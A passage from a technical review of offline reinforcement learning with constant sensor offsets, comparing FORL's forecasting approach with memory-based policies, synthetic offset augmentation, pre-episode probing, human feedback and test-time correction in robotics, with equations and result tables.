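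The changes in offset should cause problems for the diffusion model. Each change affects the model's inputs at the moment it happens, although Ada and colleagues describe those inputs as unaffected by the offset. If the offset rises from 2 to 3.5 metres while the robot moves 0.1 metres north, the reading rises by 1.6 metres. A window of 256 steps contains about five such jumps, which do not occur in the training data.

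When the offsets jump instead of staying constant, the diffusion model's score falls on three tasks, for example from 57.1 to 46.2 on maze2d-medium. On antmaze-medium, however, it rises from 5.0 to 24.6. The increase is large for four of the five sets of offsets, so a single lucky series cannot explain it. Ada and colleagues give no explanation. The jumps might help the model leave a wrong region, or the two evaluations might differ in some other way, such as how the agent behaved before its window was full. Until someone finds the cause, the score of 5.0 is weak evidence that the diffusion model cannot work in this maze.

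A more specialised method could use the jumps. Since the robot cannot move 1.6 metres in one step, the agent could detect the change, subtract the expected movement of 0.1 metres, and infer that the offset had risen by 1.5 metres. Any earlier estimate of the offset would remain useful after the change.

FORL did worse than the uncorrected policy in two cases here. On maze2d-medium with the Australian offsets, it scored 17.8, compared with 31.6 for the uncorrected policy and 55.7 for the diffusion model alone. On the smallest ant maze with set B, it scored 61.4, compared with 63.8 for the uncorrected policy.

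### Readings that are also scaled

The preliminary test on maze2d-large, in which the position readings were both scaled and shifted, used the observation function o = c · s + b with a new scale c for each episode. The scale came from another series in the same set:

c = 0.5 + 0.5 · exp(x′/2),

where x′ is the series value after the same kind of rescaling as before. For x′ = 0.6, c is about 1.17, and for x′ = −0.4 it is about 0.91. A movement of 1 metre then changes the reading by 1.17 or 0.91 metres. The scale no longer cancels when the agent subtracts one reading from the next, so the action-effect sequence contains errors throughout.

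With both scaling and offsets, FORL scored 34.0 on average and the forecast alone scored 7.7. With offsets only, the scores were 38.8 and 7.1. FORL therefore tolerated moderate scaling in this maze, although results varied widely between sets. Its score fell from 34.9 to 13.8 with set B but rose from 12.0 to 27.5 with exchange rates. Ada and colleagues did not use their usual five random seeds for this test and report no standard deviations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

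### Would past offsets be known and predictable?

Finding a past offset requires a correct measurement to compare with the sensor's reading. If that measurement were available immediately, the robot could use it to correct the current episode and would not need a forecast. FORL's main setting therefore fits cases where the correct measurement arrives late. Ada and colleagues mention data withheld for privacy or regulatory reasons, but they do not report how long such delays are in practice.

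The accuracy of the forecast depends heavily on the time since the last known offset. Suppose the offset follows a random walk, with independent changes between episodes that have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The best forecast is then the last known offset, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres after one episode, 0.5 metres after 25 and 1 metre after 100. For a robot that runs ten episodes a day, daily measurements would give fairly good forecasts, while measurements every ten days would give poor ones.

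Recalibration can also interrupt the pattern. If a technician measures a joint's error and resets its zero mark, the next offset starts near zero regardless of the previous ones. The useful quantity to forecast is then the sensor's drift since the last reset. Nothing in the benchmark's description suggests that its series contain such resets.

Some real offsets might be easy to predict. A sensor that responds to temperature could have a daily cycle, as electricity demand does, and Lag-Llama's date and time inputs would then be useful. Other offsets may be unrelated from one run to the next, for instance if the error depends on how someone mounted a camera that morning. Past offsets would then show only the usual range. Even that could help FORL, because closest match depends more on having a set of plausible offsets than on an accurate mean.

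Simple forecasts, combined with the same candidate states, would be informative baselines. They could repeat the last revealed offset, repeat the value from one day earlier, or draw offsets at random from the revealed history. Ada and colleagues report none of these baselines for revealed offsets, so it is unclear how much of FORL's advantage comes from Lag-Llama's ability to recognise patterns and how much from knowing roughly how large the offsets tend to be.

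## Training on varied offsets, and calibrating before or during an episode

FORL trains on correct readings only, and its agent gets no calibration time and no outside help during an episode. Engineers can often relax one of these conditions by putting offsets into the training data, letting the robot make a short test movement before it starts work, or having a person correct it. Most tests of these ideas come from robotics, and many concern errors in how a robot moves, so only some results carry over to sensor offsets.

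### A new offset for every training episode

OpenAI's robotic hand is an early example of training on offsets. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy in simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation, then ran it on a real hand. They added two Gaussian errors to the policy's readings in training, one drawn once per episode and the other at every step:

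oₜ = sₜ + b + εₜ.

The first error, b, is a constant offset that changes between episodes, as in the formal problem.

The policy was an LSTM, a network that carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Andrychowicz and colleagues reasoned that a policy with memory could identify whatever stays fixed during an episode, such as the object's weight, and adapt to it. Memory is essential for handling offsets. Suppose the goal is at 5 metres and the offset is +2 or −2 metres with equal probability. If the sensor reads 5 metres, the robot is at either 3 or 7 metres, and it should move forward in the first case and back in the second. A policy that has stored a reading of 2 metres from a recent collision with the wall at 0 can infer that the offset is +2 and move the robot forward.

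During training, the simulator gave error-free measurements to the value network but not to the policy. The researchers say the policy transferred to the real hand because of the combination of randomisation and calibration, memory, and the scale of training. Their 384 machines generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. With that much practice, which an offline learner doesn't get, a policy can discover by trial and error which movements reveal a hidden error.

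Later work on robotic hands differs in which errors it redraws and when. *Sequential Dexterity* (2023) lists both correlated and uncorrelated noise on the readings. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) redraws an error of up to 8 millimetres per axis in the object's position at every control step. Because this error keeps changing, a policy with memory gets no practice at finding a constant offset.

### Adding synthetic offsets to recorded data

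An offline learner could still train on offsets, because they are easy to add to a dataset. One draws a vector b, adds it to every state in a recorded trajectory, and leaves the actions and rewards unchanged. Repeating this with new draws gives as many versions of the trajectory as desired. A policy with memory then trains on the altered sequences.

Adding a constant offset to the sensor readings in a recorded trajectory gives exactly what a robot with that offset would have recorded while taking the same actions, because a sensor offset changes neither the motion nor the reward. Few other disturbances can be reproduced by editing old recordings. On a more slippery floor, for example, the same actions would have taken the robot to different places.

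This baseline would be a natural comparison for FORL, but Ada and colleagues do not include it, and none of the other studies discussed here tests it with offline reinforcement learning. It might not work well, for several reasons.

The engineers would have to choose a range for the offset b, and the policy might fail outside it. FORL-DM doesn't need a range because its inputs don't depend on b.

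The data may also contain few movements that reveal an offset, because whoever chose the recorded actions knew the true state. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports a similar problem in a task where a robot had to pick up a block with the nearer arm but could not see the block at first. When the operators knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the trained policies chose the correct arm in 50 to 53 per cent of trials, which is no better than guessing. When the operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. Adding offsets to recordings that lack such movements would make the policy uncertain without showing it how to reduce that uncertainty.

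Offline reinforcement learning could in principle assign a high value to a movement that reveals the offset, even if the data rarely contain it, but this depends on how the value function is trained. Q values learned from clean states don't include the benefit of revealing the offset, because they are computed as if the robot will know its state at the next step. Choosing the action with the highest average of these Q values over the states the robot might be in therefore ignores that benefit.

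### Joint offsets in training data

The closest available evidence is another experiment in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*. A two-armed robot had to take a test tube from a rack, pass it to the other arm and insert it into a second rack. The team added fixed offsets to the 14 recorded joint angles and fine-tuned a large pretrained policy on four mixtures of 100 demonstrations each. Each mixture had four groups of 25 demonstrations, with one offset vector per group. The test robot had no added offset.

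| Training mixture | Success in the precise phase |
|---|---|
| All clean | 63.3% |
| 25 clean, 75 with offsets | 66.7% |
| None clean, offsets that average to zero | 20.0% |
| None clean, offsets that do not | 26.7% |

Offsets in three quarters of the data did no measurable harm, but replacing the last clean quarter with offset data lowered performance by 40 percentage points. With 30 trials per mixture, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that drop is about 15 to 59 points.

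In the last two mixtures, the policy trained on four offset vectors, none of them zero, so a correctly calibrated robot was a new case. Four vectors are far too few to teach a general rule in a 14-dimensional space. Drawing a new vector for every demonstration might work better. The team suggests that the policy trained on the second mixture relied less on its joint readings and more on its cameras. A maze robot with only a position sensor cannot do this. The team reports no test of these four policies on a robot with a new offset, which would be more relevant here.

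The team had the policy output changes in joint angle instead of absolute angles. Suppose an encoder reads 4° too high and the joint moves from 30° to 35°. The recorded absolute target is 39°, but the recorded change is 5°, the same as on an accurate robot. If a dataset contains equal amounts of data from both robots and the policy predicts absolute targets from images alone, the same image can be labelled 35° or 39°. Minimising squared error would make the policy predict 37°, which is wrong for both robots.

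Relative targets help during execution too. An accurate robot's absolute command of 35° would take the miscalibrated joint to a true angle of 31°, whereas a command to move by 5° from the current position works on both robots. Andrychowicz and colleagues similarly used relative targets because they could not measure their robot hand's absolute joint angles precisely.

This removes the error from the action but not from the state. The policy still receives a reading of 34° and may choose the movement that suits 34°. In the maze tasks, the actions are already pushes that are not defined by absolute position, so the losses reported for uncorrected policies come entirely from the error in the state.

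### Actuation bias and sensor offset

An actuation bias is a constant error in how a robot carries out its commands. If u is the commanded movement and c is the bias, the robot's true position changes from s to s′ = s + u + c. With a sensor offset b as well, the measured movement is

o′ − o = (s′ + b) − (s + b) = u + c.

The difference between measured and commanded movement is therefore c, wherever the robot is. If an arm receives a command to move 100 millimetres and its readings change by 107, the bias c is 7 millimetres. The sensor offset b cancels, as it does in FORL's action-effect sequence, so the agent still needs something like a collision to find b.

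An arm bias and a sensor offset are harder to tell apart when the commands are absolute positions. Suppose the command is 500 millimetres and the sensor reads 507. The arm may have a bias of 7 millimetres and really be at 507, or it may be at 500 with a sensor that reads 7 millimetres too high. The second case requires a motor controller with its own accurate sensor. A controller that uses the faulty sensor moves the arm until the reading is 500, which puts the arm at 493 with no visible discrepancy. A joint encoder with a misplaced zero usually causes this problem, because the motor controller relies on the same encoder.

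### Learning from past actions and their consequences

In *Reflective VLA*, Lian, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested memory in vision-language-action models under a constant actuation bias. These models choose robot actions from camera images, the robot's own measurements and a written instruction, and they usually use only the current observation. Reflective VLA also receives up to seven earlier triplets, each containing an observation, the ten-step block of actions that followed, and the observation after that block.

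The calibration test used a policy with memory. In each episode, the simulator drew one bias, up to 10 millimetres in either direction along each axis and up to 3° of rotation, and added it to every absolute command for the position of the robot's hand. The researchers had added biases of the same kind to the training data by replaying demonstrations in the simulator and keeping the successful ones.

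| Information from earlier steps | Success with calibration bias |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Observations | 55.0% |
| Observations and actions | 57.4% |
| Observations, actions and their consequences | 61.3% |

The full version's gain of 6.1 points comes from its memory, since the policy without memory trained on the same data. The history had to include each action together with its result, as FORL's action-effect sequence does, and a longer history alone was not enough. The success rate rose with the number of triplets, from 57.4 per cent with one to 58.4 with three and 61.3 with seven.

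The gain is modest for an error that two observations should reveal, perhaps partly because the policy chooses its first ten actions before it has any triplet. Lian and colleagues also warn that a policy given a history may learn to continue its past actions instead of responding to the current observation. They varied the spacing between triplets in training to discourage this.

The method would probably work for a sensor offset if the robot receives absolute commands and its controller has a separate, accurate sensor, because the discrepancy then equals b. If the controller shares the faulty sensor, or if the actions are pushes, most triplets would carry no information about the offset. The policy would then need triplets from collisions, and seven triplets may not include any.

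The same study also tested a real robot with its camera in positions absent from the training data, without telling the policy where the camera was. Memory raised the success rate from 32 to 76 per cent for placing an object in a box, and from 16 to 64 per cent for a smaller bowl, with 25 trials per condition. But a moved camera is easier to detect than a constant offset. When the camera turns, the same arm movement goes in a different direction across the image, so the error does not cancel between successive images.

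### A short probe before each episode

Instead of waiting for the task to produce evidence, a robot can begin with a few movements chosen for the purpose. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, developed such a method, called PEA (Probe, Estimate, Act). It models the movement of each axis as

Δx = k · g · a + β,

where a is the command, k is the normal movement per unit of command, g is a gain that should be 1, and β is a drift caused by an outside force such as a load. Commands may also take effect after a delay of up to three steps.

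The probe takes 30 steps. The robot waits for two steps, then pushes each of six axes in turn with the commands +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and then closes and opens its gripper in four steps. Because the commands on each axis sum to zero, the effects of the drift and the gain can be distinguished.

For example, let k be 10 millimetres, the gain 1.6 and the drift 1 millimetre per step, with no delay. The normal response to the four pushes is 5, 5, −5 and −5 millimetres, and the measured response is 9, 9, −7 and −7. The measured values sum to 4 millimetres over four steps, so the drift is 1 millimetre per step. The gain is the sum of each measured value times its normal value, divided by the sum of the squared normal values: (45 + 45 + 35 + 35)/100 = 1.6. PEA then rescales later commands. To produce the normal 5-millimetre movement, it sends 0.25 instead of 0.5, since 16 × 0.25 + 1 = 5.

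Liu and colleagues tested this with a frozen policy on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated table-top tasks. The changed conditions were a stiffer or softer controller, a downward force of 15 or 30 newtons, and a delay of one or two steps. The table compares the full identifier with simpler versions and with Liu and colleagues' own versions of two earlier calibration methods.

| Correction | Probe steps | Success, normal robot | Success, changed robot |
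|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98% | 61.0% |
| Gain only | 30 | 99% | 38.0% |
| Gain and delay | 30 | 98% | 78.0% |
| Gain, delay and drift | 30 | 100% | 89.7% |
| Gain only, from random movements | 30 | 96% | 66.5% |
| Affine correction from random movements | 500 | 74% | 71.8% |

A correction based on the wrong model can be worse than no correction. When the controller is delayed, the version that estimates only the gain matches the response from one push with the next push, which is in the opposite direction. Its estimated gain can then become negative and reverse the commands, and it never succeeded in the delay tests. The full identifier also lowered success with the softer controller on a second set of tasks, from 79 to 62 per cent, because its model only approximates a change in stiffness.

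With the same estimator, a 30-step probe that moved one axis at a time gave a mean gain error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 12.9 to 14.8 per cent for 30-step probes that moved all axes at once. In a test on a real arm carrying a 200-gram load, the complete method succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the uncorrected policy in 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

PEA cannot detect a sensor offset, because its estimates depend only on changes in the readings. The probe takes place in free space and, with a normal controller, returns the arm to roughly where it started. The probe is therefore safe, but it also avoids the contacts that could reveal b.

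The general procedure would still apply, with a different probe and a correction that subtracts b̂ from the readings. But 30 steps might not be enough. Suppose the maze robot starts at a random position in a square room 10 metres wide and moves 0.2 metres per step. Fifteen steps north and 15 east cover 3 metres in each direction, so the robot has a 30 per cent chance of reaching each wall and a 9 per cent chance of reaching both. Reaching both could take up to 100 steps. An arm that can measure the torque needed to hold each joint against gravity might need fewer steps, at least for joints where that torque depends on the angle.

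In the main tests, Liu and colleagues reset the simulator after the probe, so the task always began from the original state. A real robot would have to move its arm back instead. In a separate check, the arm returned to within 2 millimetres of its starting position without moving any objects.

### Feedback from an observer

A person watching the robot may see where it really is. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, use feedback such as "more to the left", which says how to improve an action without saying what the best one would be. A network learns to predict this feedback from the current reading and the proposed action. At deployment, it adjusts the action repeatedly,

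aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ),

until the changes become small. Here φ is the predicted correction.

One test used a simulated four-legged robot that walks to a goal 5 to 15 metres away. It scans its surroundings with a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. The researchers rotated the scan by a constant 15°, so obstacles appeared to the robot in the wrong directions.

| Condition | Success | Collisions |
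|---|---|---|
| Correct lidar | 93% | 2% |
| Rotated lidar | 72% | 24% |
| Rotated lidar, after 500 feedback labels | 82% | 15% |

The feedback recovered about half of the lost success in this test, where a path planner supplied the labels. In a separate experiment, collecting 500 labels from people took just under 40 minutes.

That is reasonable for a lidar that stays misaligned for weeks but not for an error that changes in every episode. The feedback network has no memory and receives only the current reading and action. If it has learned to correct a rotation of +15°, it may make the error from a rotation of −15° worse. The lidar error also differs from an additive offset because it moves each distance to another direction in the scan instead of adding a constant to it. Schiavi and colleagues also tested a constant bias in a simulated billiards game by shifting the observed positions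 of the balls. Feedback recovered part of the loss about ten times faster than further reinforcement learning.

If engineers know that the error has the form o = s + b, they need much less feedback. One correct position report gives b. An observer who can say only whether the robot's estimate is too far east or west can still halve the range of possible offsets with each answer. Nine answers reduce a range of 10 metres to about 2 centimetres. CueLearner needs hundreds of labels because it assumes nothing about the cause of the error and has to learn how to correct actions throughout the environment.

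### What to keep from one episode to the next

A robot that has found a correction could save time by starting the next episode with it. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when this works for errors in a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. A planner uses the predictions to choose actions that should lead to a goal image.

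They ran nine action sequences from the same simulated state and compared each prediction with the actual result. The average of the nine errors is the part common to all actions. In an object-pushing task, this common error made up 43 to 79 per cent of the total squared error, depending on the object's shape. It affects planning much as a sensor offset does. If every prediction equals the true outcome plus e, the planner treats the goal g as reached when the true outcome is g − e, just as a robot with a sensor offset stops where its reading matches the goal.

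Refitting one correction vector throughout each episode raised success from 48.7 to 72.0 per cent for a familiar object and from 24.7 to 40.7 per cent for an unfamiliar one. Reusing the final vector from the previous episode gave 45.3 and 16.0 per cent, worse than with no correction.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose offsets have mean zero, variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between consecutive episodes. If the agent subtracts the previous offset from the current one, the remaining error has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ², so reuse helps only if ρ is above 0.5. For uncorrelated offsets, reuse doubles the mean squared error, and Niu and colleagues measured a 1.86- to 1.97-fold increase. Subtracting ρ times the previous offset is safer, because the remaining variance is (1 − ρ²)σ², which never exceeds σ². A forecaster can do something similar by giving less weight to the past when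 it is uninformative.

In two simulated manipulation tasks, the study also compared a constant bias in the arm's horizontal commands that was the same in all episodes with one that changed between episodes. When the bias changed, the researchers also halved the strength of the commands. A fast learner updated part of the world model during each episode and then reset, while a slow learner updated after each episode and kept what it had learned.

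| Task and command bias | No learning | Fast learner | Slow learner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, none | 79.3% | 78.7% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Puzzle, fixed | 27.3% | 62.7% | 73.3% | 78.7% |
| Puzzle, new each episode | 11.3% | 42.7% | 31.3% | 45.3% |
| Scene, none | 96.7% | 94.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Scene, fixed | 55.3% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 93.3% |
| Scene, new each episode | 28.0% | 62.7% | 48.7% | 58.0% |

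When the bias changed in every episode, the fast learner did better than the slow one on both Puzzle and Scene. With a fixed bias, the slow learner did better on Puzzle, and the two did about equally well on Scene. In maze layouts that recurred often, a fast learner that never reset did better than one that reset.

These are errors in predictions and commands, which show up whenever the robot acts. A learner that compares predicted with measured movement would not detect a sensor offset in open space, however often it updated. The advice about forgetting should still apply to any method that does detect one. A robot whose joint zeros stay wrong for months should keep its correction, while a robot in the setting of Ada and colleagues should keep only what helps predict the next offset.

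### The case for adaptive policies and what they cost

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that offline learning should prepare a policy to improve after deployment. Such a policy needs memory, and it must sometimes try uncertain actions and correct itself when new evidence arrives. Common offline methods discourage this exploration by steering the policy away from actions that are rare in the data.

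They favour a Bayesian approach, in which the agent considers every environment that is consistent with its data. During deployment, it updates the probability of each environment M from its history h:

p(M | data, h) ∝ p(M | data) · p(h | M).

A good policy under this belief explores when the information is worth more than the reward the action is expected to lose. For sensor offsets, engineers would have to add the possible values of b to the set of environments. The training data can show which movements are possible at each place, but they contain no offsets and can't be used to estimate how likely a future offset is.

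The main objection to relaxing caution is that offline methods tend to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that this problem returns when caution is relaxed, but reply that an adaptive policy can remain moderately cautious and that long simulated rollouts can limit the overestimation. Another objection is that offline training should only provide a stable starting point and leave adaptation to later methods. Ni and colleagues think this works when further interaction is plentiful, but that a policy trained too narrowly may never try the actions it needs.

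They do not measure the drawbacks of adaptability when nothing has changed, but the robotics studies do. Reflective VLA succeeded in 97.6 per cent of standard tasks, compared with 96.9 per cent for the version without memory, but each decision took 178 milliseconds instead of 124. With a normal robot, PEA's identifier scored 100 and 97 per cent on two sets of tasks, compared with 98 per cent on both for the uncorrected policy, but it needed 30 extra steps per episode.

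The 500-step calibration in the PEA comparison lowered success on the normal robot much more, from 98 to 74 per cent, but raised it on the changed robots from 61.0 to 71.8 per cent. If a fraction p of episodes involve such a change, the calibration raises average success only when 10.8p exceeds 24(1 − p), that is, when p is above 69 per cent.

Some of the performance lost by training on varied offsets may be unavoidable. A policy trained only on clean data can rely on its reading from the first step, but one trained on offsets of several metres can't, even when the sensor is accurate, because in open space an offset could produce the same readings. Until something reveals the offset, the policy has to allow for many possible positions. Engineers could reduce this loss by setting the offset to zero in some training episodes. If half the episodes have no offset and the policy learns this proportion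 correctly, it starts a typical episode treating the reading as equally likely to be right or wrong. A larger share would improve performance with accurate sensors but make the policy slower to detect faulty ones, so the right share depends on how often the sensors are accurate in use.
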